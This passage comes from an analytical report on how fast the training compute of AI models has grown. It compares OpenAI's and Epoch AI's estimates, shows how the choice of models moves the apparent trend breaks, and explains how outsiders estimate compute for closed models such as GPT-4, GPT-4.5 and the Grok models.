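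That analysis, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, covers data up to May 2024 and has more than three times as many compute estimates. It drops the threshold of 0.76 standard deviations and defines frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Epoch AI found this definition simpler, less sensitive to outliers and closer to its intuitive idea of a frontier model. The new definition also selects models by size, but it doesn't assume that the largest models form a separate population.

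The change of definition alone makes a large difference to the estimated growth rate. In the new data, frontier compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024 under the new definition, but by a factor of only 3.7 under the old one.

Epoch AI now describes a single frontier trend that grew quickly until about 2018 and then slowed to 4.2 times a year, instead of a third era in which a new trend split off in 2015. The estimated date of the slowdown ranges from October 2016 to August 2019, and the estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. This description is close to the single-trend interpretation that Sevilla considered less convincing in 2022.

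The large-scale group's slower growth also disappeared in the new analysis. The 2022 estimate was that the group's training compute grew by a factor of 2.3 a year. The new estimates are 4.2 a year for frontier models since 2018 and 4.1 for all notable models from 2010 to 2024. If the largest models and the average model grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, as it would in a single population with a steady spread. The new figures don't rule out a one-off jump in 2015 or 2016, but they no longer support a separate trend with its own slope.

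Epoch AI's later study of what drives compute growth also fits one trend to the largest models. Its current overview of findings gives a single growth rate for frontier language models, about 5x per year since 2020. In *AI Models*, the database that grew out of the 2022 dataset, Epoch AI now uses "large-scale" to mean any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The trend line fitted to the original large-scale group did not reach that level until about 2020.

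## How the choice of models moves the compute break

OpenAI and Epoch AI estimated training compute in much the same way, but OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018 and Epoch AI found 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold at OpenAI's rate and about 1,500-fold at Epoch AI's. In an appendix to its 2022 paper, Epoch AI named three differences that might account for this: it had more systems, covered more years, and treated large-scale systems as a separate group. It concluded that either the extra years or the separate group was enough to explain the gap.

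### From 5.7 months back to 3.4

Epoch AI restricted its data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017, and refitted the trend lines. (Its text misdates AlphaZero to December 2018, but its table uses the correct date.) The doubling times below are in months, with 95% intervals in brackets. The large-scale group starts in September 2015.

| Systems | To December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
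|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) |
| Large-scale | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2) |

Over the shorter period, the doubling time for all systems falls to 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Epoch AI had 31 systems in that period, about twice as many as OpenAI, so sample size seems to matter little. Leaving out the seven large-scale systems raises the doubling time to 4.5 months.

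Epoch AI considered two explanations for these results: a single trend slowed after 2017, or a large-scale trend split off in 2015 and OpenAI mixed it with the rest. It preferred the second, partly because training compute for regular-scale systems grew at about the same pace before and after 2017, while a single fast trend had failed to predict later models.

Neither reading fully accounts for the 5.7-month doubling time over the whole period. For all systems, compute doubles every 3.7 months in the earlier period and every 4.5 months in the later one, so a continuous trend would double about every 4 months overall. The whole-period figure is longer because there is a 20-fold drop between the two trend lines, from 1 × 10^21 FLOP at the end of the earlier line to 5 × 10^19 at the start of the later one. The gap between the regular-scale lines is about fivefold.

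The short periods probably give slopes that are too steep, partly because AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero come at the end of the earlier period. This is more plausible than developers suddenly cutting their compute in December 2017. For all systems and for regular-scale systems, the intervals in both periods include 5.7 months, so the data are consistent with one rate throughout.

Epoch AI did not report a fit to OpenAI's own list of systems, but a rough one can be made from twelve of them, using OpenAI's published calculations for eleven and Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. A least-squares line through these points has a doubling time of 3.3 months, with a 95% interval of about 2.4 to 5.4 months. The doubling time is 3.7 months without AlphaGo Zero, and 4.2 months without both AlphaGo Zero and DQN, the Atari network far below the rest. No single outlier accounts for OpenAI's rate, but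 together these two shorten the doubling time by almost a month. The 95% interval for all twelve points also overlaps Epoch AI's range of 4.9 to 6.8 months, so the two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

An outlier's effect on the trend depends on where it falls in the period. AlphaGo Zero comes at the end of OpenAI's series, so it makes the trend steeper. AlphaGo Zero comes near the start of a series that begins in 2016, such as Epoch AI's later record-setting models, so it makes that trend flatter.

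The compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero has also changed. Epoch AI once described AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, in line with Carey's estimate of 1.6 × 10^23 for AlphaGo Zero. A newer Epoch AI list, which runs to September 2025, has AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/250 of Carey's estimate, with no explanation for the change. The lower figure may cover only training the network and leave out the simulated games that produced the training data, though those games used most of the compute.

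With the lower value, compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months, and then about 480-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, doubling every 3.5 months. The older value gives the opposite pattern, with fast growth up to AlphaGo Zero and a stall after it. But DeepMind had to run the self-play games to train the program, so the older value is a better guide to the size of the project.

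### What each selection rule measures

Epoch AI's notable models, which it called milestone models in 2022, show how much compute a typical important model uses, which can be far less than the largest models use. The scatter is also wide. In Epoch AI's newer list, the trend line explains 60% of the variation in log compute. The selection also depends partly on compute, because a model can now qualify as notable by costing more than a million dollars to develop, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Few early models could have cost that much, so this criterion mostly adds expensive recent models, which would make growth look faster.

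OpenAI's selection of large, well-known results comes closer to tracking the biggest training runs. A stricter selection includes only record-setting models, but the result then depends on a handful of systems, and adding one to the database can move a break.

In Epoch AI's 2022 paper, for example, the fitted line for record-setting models jumped more than 300-fold in 2015, around the time of AlphaGo. In Epoch AI's newer list, AlphaGo's first version, from October 2015, has an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, only 1.3 times as much as SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014. The record had already risen about 90-fold between June and December 2014. If these estimates are right, most of the jump came almost a year before AlphaGo and had nothing to do with it.

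Training compute tends to grow faster among Epoch AI's current frontier models, which were among the ten largest when released, than among the notable models. As developers release more models each year, the ten largest lie further above the average, even if the average grows at a constant rate.

Counting only language models raises the growth rate for a different reason. The original transformer of June 2017 used about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, while Google's 2016 translation system had used almost a thousand times as much. A trend that starts in 2017 therefore includes all the growth that language models needed to catch up with the largest systems.

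Growth estimates for single companies are even less certain. Epoch AI found that training compute for OpenAI's five flagship GPT models grew by a factor of 10.9 a year, with a 90% interval from 4.0 to 62.6. Using all of OpenAI's top models lowered the estimate to 5.3.

### The 2024 study

Epoch AI's 2024 study, by Sevilla and Roldán, applied several of these rules to one database. The database had 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, while the earlier paper had 98 for 2010 to 2022. Growth figures are the factor by which compute rises each year, with 90% intervals.

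| Models | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7 to 4.6) |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.7) |
| Ten largest at release | From about 2018 | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5 (7.4 to 12.2) |
| Ten largest language models | From about mid-2020 | 5.0 (3.1 to 7.3) |

The choice of ten makes little difference to the growth rate for 2010 to 2024, which stays between 5.15 and 5.44 for any number from 5 to 20. Epoch AI's separate study of what drives the growth also found similar slopes for the top 5, 10 and 15 models, and similar results for start years of 2017, 2018 and 2019.

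Training compute for language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year, doubling every 3.7 months, almost as fast as OpenAI's original trend. Once the largest language models had caught up with the frontier around 2020, their growth slowed to a factor of about 5 a year. A growth rate close to OpenAI's can therefore appear temporarily while one field catches up.

In the database, extending the data from June 2020 to May 2024 raises the growth rate of training compute from 3.2 to 4.1 times a year for notable models, but lowers it from 6.9 to 5.3 for the ten largest (frontier) models. The evidence for the frontier slowdown is stronger than for the speedup among notable models. Adding a kink to the frontier trend line lowers the BIC by 21 points, even without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. For notable models, a kink raises the BIC by 6, so a single line fits well enough.

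How much the frontier slowed depends on whether the fit includes outliers and on the shape of the break. Excluding the two AlphaGo systems, compute grows 4.2 times a year after 2018 if only the slope changes at the break, or 4.8 times if the level can jump too. Including them lowers those rates to 3.3 and 4.4. Epoch AI quotes the 3.3 figure in its text, but in its table the fit with a jump has the better BIC, lower by 6 points. The doubling time since 2018 could be from 5.3 to 7 months, before allowing for uncertainty in the slopes.

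Epoch AI also cites a 2023 analysis by Lohn, which used only models close to the previous record and found a slowdown after about 2017. Two different rules for choosing the largest models therefore give a similar date. Epoch AI suggested, though not confidently, that early deep learning experiments had been small compared with the computers available, so developers could expand them quickly until runs of about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

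Sevilla and Roldán then extended the trend from GPT-3 to check whether it matched later models. If compute grew by a factor of 4 each year, the largest model would have used 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023. With a factor of 5, it would have used 3 × 10^25. They estimate that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. This is a weak test because the growth rates came from data that included GPT-4.

The rates based only on data up to June 2020 allow a fairer comparison. If compute had grown 3.2 to 6.9 times a year from GPT-3's level, it would have reached between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release. The estimate for GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that almost any plausible value would.

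More recent estimates of compute growth are close to those from 2024. Epoch AI's headline figure for notable models since 2010 is 4.4 times a year, while the regression on the same page, based on 428 models, gives 4.7. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of the five largest language models grows about 5 times a year from 2020, and Epoch AI's overview gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives about 5 times a year for the most compute-intensive models. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a doubling time of 5.3 months from a new fit to Epoch AI's frontier models. But all of these rely on Epoch AI's data or cover many of the same models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

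### Moving the start from 2012 to 2010

In the 2022 paper, seven systems from 2010 and 2011 could belong to either of the first two eras. Moving them from one era to the other barely changes either doubling time, so the doubling times can't show which year the second era began.

The levels of the fitted lines are better evidence of the date. If the later era starts in 2010, its line for all systems begins about 5 times as high as the end of the earlier line. If it starts in 2012, the gap is about 30-fold. A large gap suggests that growth had already sped up before the chosen date. When extended back, the lines cross in about 2008 for all systems and 2009 for regular-scale systems, whichever starting year Epoch AI used. Those dates are rough because Epoch AI rounded the levels and had few systems from just before 2010.

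The evidence for a break before AlexNet comes down to a few systems. In 2010, the old trend line stood at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. Of the ten models from 2010 and 2011 in Epoch AI's newer list, five are within about six times the level of that line, extended at its old rate. The other five are roughly 70 to 200 times above it:

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| RNN LM, a language model from Johns Hopkins University | September 2010 | 5.4 × 10^16 |
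| Deep Autoencoders, from the University of Toronto | April 2011 | 3.7 × 10^16 |
| High Performance CNN, from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA | July 2011 | 2.6 × 10^16 |
| CNN Committee for the digit dataset MNIST, from IDSIA | September 2011 | 5.2 × 10^16 |
| CNN Committee for the character dataset NIST, from IDSIA | September 2011 | 2.6 × 10^16 |

AlexNet came two years after RNN LM and used about 9 times as much compute, which is a doubling about every 8 months. Another 2012 model in the list, an image network from July, used slightly more compute than AlexNet. An analyst who starts the series with AlexNet, as OpenAI did, leaves out the evidence that growth was already faster.

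Epoch AI chose 2010 mainly by looking at what researchers were doing, rather than by a statistical search. Researchers were already training large models on graphics chips, and some deep networks were beating older methods at recognising handwritten digits and modelling language. Speech researchers also turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won its competition. Epoch AI said the starting date was open to reasonable debate.

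### Bias in the older data

The sample from before 2010 is small and not random. Many early papers omit the details needed to estimate compute. The papers that do include them tend to describe systems that became famous, often because later research built on them. The Perceptron is on OpenAI's list partly because neural networks eventually succeeded. A program that used a lot of compute but belonged to an abandoned line of research is much less likely to be listed.

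A bias of this kind changes the growth rate only if it gets stronger or weaker over time. Epoch AI expected less-cited papers to use less compute, so adding them evenly across the years would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But obscure recent papers are easier to find than obscure old ones. Epoch AI therefore thought a larger sample would make the doubling time before 2010 slightly longer, which would strengthen the case for a break.

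The opposite bias is also possible. If the famous early systems used little compute for their time and later lists favour models that used a lot, the rise from one era to the next will look too steep. To account for the whole break, though, the selection would have to become about 500,000 times more biased towards large models between 2010 and 2022, because compute grew that much more by doubling every 5.6 months than it would have by doubling every 21.3 months. A smaller bias could easily move the apparent date of the break by a few years, because so few systems lie on either side of it.

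### The estimates compared

The table converts yearly growth into doubling times. The intervals are 95% for Epoch AI's 2022 paper and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, and 90% for the rest.

| Source | Models | Period | Selection rule | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 10, by Epoch AI's count | 1959 to 2012 | Older headline results | About 24 |
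| Epoch AI, 2022 | 19 | 1952 to 2009 | Milestone | 21.3 (17.0 to 29.3) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 | 1952 to 2011 | Milestone | 19.6 (15.6 to 25.0) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 10 | 1952 to 2009 | Record-setting | 19.9 (14.4 to 30.4) |
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 | 2012 to 2017 | Well-known, large for their time | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 31 | September 2012 to December 2017 | Milestone | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 98 | 2010 to 2022 | Milestone | 5.6 (5.0 to 6.2) |
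| Epoch AI, 2022 | 91 | 2012 to 2022 | Milestone | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.7) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 16 | September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 9.9 (7.7 to 17.1) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 7 | 2016 to 2022 | Record-setting, with AlphaGo | 8.5 (2.3 to 19.3) |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | OpenAI's list plus 7 | 2018 to 2020 | Largest runs | More than 24 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 333 | 2010 to May 2024 | Notable | 5.9 (5.5 to 6.4) |
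| Epoch AI, 2024 | Not given | 2010 to May 2024 | Ten largest at release | 5.0 (4.8 to 5.2) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Not given | 2018 to May 2024 | Ten largest at release | 5.8 (5.2 to 6.5) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Not given | June 2017 to May 2024 | Notable language models | 3.7 (3.3 to 4.2) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Not given | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | Ten largest language models | 5.2 (4.2 to 7.4) |
| Epoch AI, newer list | 428 | 2010 to September 2025 | Notable | 5.4 (5.0 to 5.7) |
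| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | 47 | September 2010 to August 2024 | Frontier | 5.3 (5.1 to 5.5) |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Not given | From 2020 | Five largest language models | 5.2 (4.6 to 6.0) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not given | Not given | Most compute-intensive | About 5.2 |

Every estimate for the older period has a doubling time of more than 19 months. Every later estimate that covers at least four years is below 10 months, and most are between 5 and 6. Over periods of that length, compute growth therefore sped up under every rule for choosing models, usually to three or four times its old rate. The interval for the large-scale group, which is based on 16 systems, only just reaches the older rates.

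Lyzhov's figure is the exception, but it covers less than three years and starts from AlphaGo Zero, whose compute level is disputed. Doubling times below 4 months appear only in the series that end in 2017 and in the one that includes language models catching up. None of the estimates implies that the faster growth began with AlexNet.

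## How estimates for closed models affect the recent compute trend

The newest part of the compute series is the least certain because outsiders have to estimate the training compute of leading developers' closed models. OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count and training compute in 2020 but gave neither for GPT-4 in 2023. Most of its competitors now also keep parameter counts, training data and chip-hours secret.

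Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries. Only nine have what Epoch calls a high-precision estimate, and eight have no figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 22 models might belong on the list. Because a trend line can't include models without figures, the recent trend depends heavily on companies that talk about their hardware, especially Elon Musk's xAI, which newer sources call SpaceXAI.

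### How outsiders estimate a closed model

Analysts can still estimate a closed model's training compute by the usual methods, counting operations or multiplying chips by time, if leaks or executives' remarks supply the inputs. Otherwise, they can divide the cost of the training run by the hourly price of a chip and multiply by the chip's speed. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI converted this into an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

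When no better method is available, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It uses the curve to estimate the closed model's compute from its score, then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.0 × 10^24.

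Those tests used openly released models such as Llama and Qwen, so they can't show how well the method works for a company with better training techniques. A model trained more efficiently scores higher for the same compute, which makes its estimated compute too high. Because techniques improve every year, this error can grow over time and distort the trend. Epoch AI limited the comparison to relatively efficient models, but it still declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others. Epoch also excludes reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, because this extra computation raises their scores.

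Epoch AI bases the error range for each estimate on how much it had to assume, so estimates made with the same method can get different grades. The examples below come from its mid-2025 list and *Compute-intensive models*, a table in its database.

| Method | Example | Grade | 90% range for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published parameters and data | Llama 3.1-405B | Confident | Factor of 3 either way |
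| Cluster and duration, from the developer's statements | Grok 3 | Confident | Factor of 3 |
| Cluster and duration, from second-hand reports | GPT-4 | Speculative | Factor of 31 |
| Cost | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Likely | Factor of 10 |
| Benchmark scores | GPT-4o | Speculative | Factor of 31 |

### GPT-4 step by step

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on reports that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Each A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision. A run of 92 days at 34% utilisation, for example, would give Epoch AI's total:

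25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 92 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% utilisation typical for large runs. Within that range, the same total would take between 104 and 62 days.

The other route starts from the leaked design. GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Only those active parameters count towards training compute. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens:

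6 × 2.8 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results agree within about 5%, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because both calculations use second-hand reports that OpenAI has not verified and that may share a source.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's training compute runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a little over a factor of 2 either way, much narrower than the factor of 31 that the estimate's grade allows.

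### Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It based the estimate on the training time on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and on xAI's statement that Grok 3 took about 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. But the estimate for Grok 2 comes partly from xAI's comparison of that model with GPT-4, so an error in the figure for GPT-4 could carry over to the estimates for both Grok models.

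Grok 3's compute estimate also depends on how long the training run lasted. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would need 136 days to reach 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. In 90 days it would reach 3.1 × 10^26, close to the 3 × 10^26 that *Slowdown After 2028* describes as possible.

Estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the same month, differ more widely. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and groups it with the models whose compute it estimated from benchmark scores. tmychow puts GPT-4.5's pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the company was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters. The model's prices, 15 times GPT-4o's for input and 10 times for output, also suggest the higher estimate.

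Epoch AI's own later *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also implies a higher figure. It uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training and suggests in a note that the model may have cost slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, those amounts would buy 1.4 × 10^26 and 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The benchmark method probably gave too low a figure because GPT-4.5's scores were disappointing for its size, which made it look like a smaller model.

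Grok 4 followed in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours and $490 million to train, but warns that xAI's statements are often vague. At 30% to 50% utilisation, those hours would yield between 2.6 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's rounded total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would require 57% utilisation, so it is hard to tell whether Grok 4 used more compute than Grok 3.

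News reports differ on what xAI claimed about Grok 4's training compute at launch. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, training Grok 4 took over ten times as much processing power as training its predecessor. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, applied the tenfold increase only to reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards the model for successful answers. If the larger claim were right, Grok 4 would have needed more than 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP. But xAI's Colossus 1 data centre held the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s from February 2025. Even at 50% utilisation from then until Grok 4's release, it could have performed only about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, so the narrower claim is much more plausible.

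The choice of model and estimate changes the apparent growth rate considerably. These figures all start from GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

| End point | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth a year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, Epoch AI's estimate | 4.6 × 10^26 | 5.0× |
| Grok 3, 90 days at 40% utilisation | 3.1 × 10^26 | 4.0× |
| GPT-4.5, from benchmarks | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.8× |
| GPT-4.5, ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 3.2× |
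| Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10^26 | 3.9× |

### How one wrong estimate changes a growth rate

Suppose compute grows by a factor of g each year, and an analyst calculates growth from two models released T years apart. If the estimate for the later model is k times too high, the calculated growth is

g × k^(1/T)

If it is k times too low, the result is g / k^(1/T), so the error matters much less over a longer period. The table shows the range of growth rates an analyst might find when compute actually grows 4.5-fold a year.

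| Time between models | Last estimate off by 2× | Off by 5× | Off by 31× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.2 to 6.4 | 2.0 to 10.1 | 0.8 to 25 |
| 5 years | 3.9 to 5.2 | 3.3 to 6.2 | 2.3 to 8.9 |
| 12 years | 4.2 to 4.8 | 3.9 to 5.1 | 3.4 to 6.0 |

A factor-of-two error in a compute estimate can make steady growth look like a sharp slowdown or speed-up over two years, but it changes the rate by only about 6% over twelve years.

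Including more models makes the fitted trend less sensitive to errors in individual compute estimates if those errors are independent. With ten evenly spaced models, an error in the last one changes the fitted slope about half as much as it would with two. But errors in estimates for closed models are often correlated, either because analysts estimate one model's compute by comparison with another's or because they use a method that produces overestimates for several recent models. Adding more models with correlated errors doesn't remove the bias.

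An error in the compute estimate for a model in the middle of the series can create an apparent break in the trend. The table below uses the published compute for GPT-3 and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, and varies only the estimate for GPT-4, within Epoch AI's 90% interval.

| GPT-4's training compute (FLOP) | Growth a year, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Growth a year, GPT-4 to Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 × 10^24 | 3.2× | 8.1× |
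| 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.5× | 5.0× |
| 4.4 × 10^25 | 5.8× | 3.4× |

Using the lowest estimate of GPT-4's training compute, the growth rate more than doubled after GPT-4, while using the highest, it fell by about 40%. The growth rate after GPT-4 would vary less if Grok 3's estimate moved up or down with GPT-4's. The central estimates show no clear break, but they are too uncertain to rule out a speedup or a slowdown.

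Errors in the estimates for closed models would not erase the break around 2010 to 2012. Epoch AI's 2022 doubling times imply that compute grew about 1.5-fold a year before the break and 4.3-fold a year after it. If every estimate at the end of the twelve-year period after the break were 31 times too high, compute would still have grown about 3.2-fold a year between the period's end points, more than twice the earlier rate.

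### Has growth slowed since GPT-4?

Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later phases that include reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, new reasoning techniques made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training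 and $2 million of post-training matches one that would otherwise cost about $200 million.

OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have required more experiments, data and time than OpenAI had when Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding.

GPT-5 fits a pattern Epoch AI noted, in which most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times GPT-4's training compute. That means growth of less than 1.6-fold a year, while training compute for the most compute-intensive models grew about 5-fold a year. The two trends can diverge because the model trained with the most compute isn't always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than 3 times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

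The evidence for a slowdown among the best models is fairly strong, even though most of them are closed. If their compute had grown 5-fold a year, it would have reached 56 times GPT-4's after two and a half years, or about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's limit of 3 times GPT-4's compute would then be too low by a factor of almost 19. Even the largest data centre in spring 2025 could have performed only about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

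The largest models show no such clear slowdown up to mid-2025. Training compute grew about 4- to 5-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3 or Grok 4, close to the earlier rate, but these figures depend mostly on what one company said about its hardware.

According to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026), the market research firm Omdia found that the number of parameters in frontier models grew more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021, but only about 5% a year after that. Training compute didn't necessarily slow as much, because it also depends on the amount of data. For example, Llama 3.1-405B has 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but Meta used about 120 times as much compute to train it.

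Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception. If post-training compute kept growing tenfold every four months, it would soon make up a large share of the total, and further increases would again require larger training runs. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also gave reasons for doubt, including possible shortages of good training data and of tasks for reinforcement learning.

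### What counts as training compute

The growth rate also depends on which computations the analyst includes. Epoch AI's database has a separate column for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model in a distinct phase. When post-training used 1% as much compute as pre-training, leaving it out made almost no difference. But if post-training compute grew tenfold every four months, it would match pre-training after eight months. An analyst who left it out would then record half the true total, and annual growth of 4.5-fold over two years would appear to be 3.2-fold.

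Chip-hours overstate the contribution of reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of the time generating answers, which uses them less efficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, a chip-hour of reinforcement learning adds half as many operations as a chip-hour of pre-training.

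Synthetic data, text that one model generates to train another, could matter even more. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the larger "teacher" model, and training on it takes about six per parameter of the smaller "student". If a teacher with ten times as many parameters wrote all the training data, generating it would take 20/6, or about 3.3 times, as much compute as training the student. Counting both would raise the student's total to about 4.3 times its training compute, even without the compute used to train the teacher. AlphaGo Zero's simulated games raise the same issue.

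Including experiments would raise the totals further. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with all spending on compute for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. Counting all research and development compute would multiply the totals by about 4 to 10 when measured in money, but probably by less when measured in operations, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

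If experiments always took the same share of compute, including them would not change the growth rate, but there is too little older data to tell whether the share has changed. Epoch AI considers it likely that GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, which would reverse their order. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

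### Whether hardware data can fill the gap in 2026

Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's overview in July 2026, a year after its release. If no larger run had taken place, record training compute would have grown only about 2.6-fold a year since GPT-4. But a larger run could easily have gone unreported, so the lack of a new record is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate of 5-fold growth a year also leaves the recent trend uncertain. The same update puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which would take about 5.7 years at that rate, so the estimate probably includes few models from 2026, if any.

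Developers and their suppliers disclose more about chips and data centres than about training runs. The table shows doubling times as growth per year.

| Measure | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2023 | About 6× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× |
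| Largest single AI data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3× |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | About 4× |

None of these measures is complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the source of the first row, covers 10% to 20% of total capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks large sites, covers an estimated 44%.

The slowdown in chip sales is the clearest change in the table, but it doesn't show that training runs slowed too. Epoch AI attributes the surge in 2023 partly to demand for inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and split its compute that year about evenly between inference and research. Those chips could have supplied Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours in about six days. A single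 run uses such a small share of a large company's capacity that the size of training runs could grow much faster or slower than total capacity for several years.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, but these totals include inference as well as training.

The largest data centre is a better guide to what is possible, because it limits how much a developer can train at one site. Its capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that training runs have also become 1.4 times as long each year. Together, these would allow training compute to grow about 4.6-fold a year, close to the rate before 2024. However, runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Developers can also exceed the single-site limit by training across several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

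According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in March 2026 was an Amazon site used by Anthropic, with the equivalent of 690,000 H100s. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, it could have performed about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly 5 times Grok 4's estimated total. A developer could therefore have kept the record for training compute growing about 5-fold a year until July 2026, but the hardware data can't show whether anyone did.

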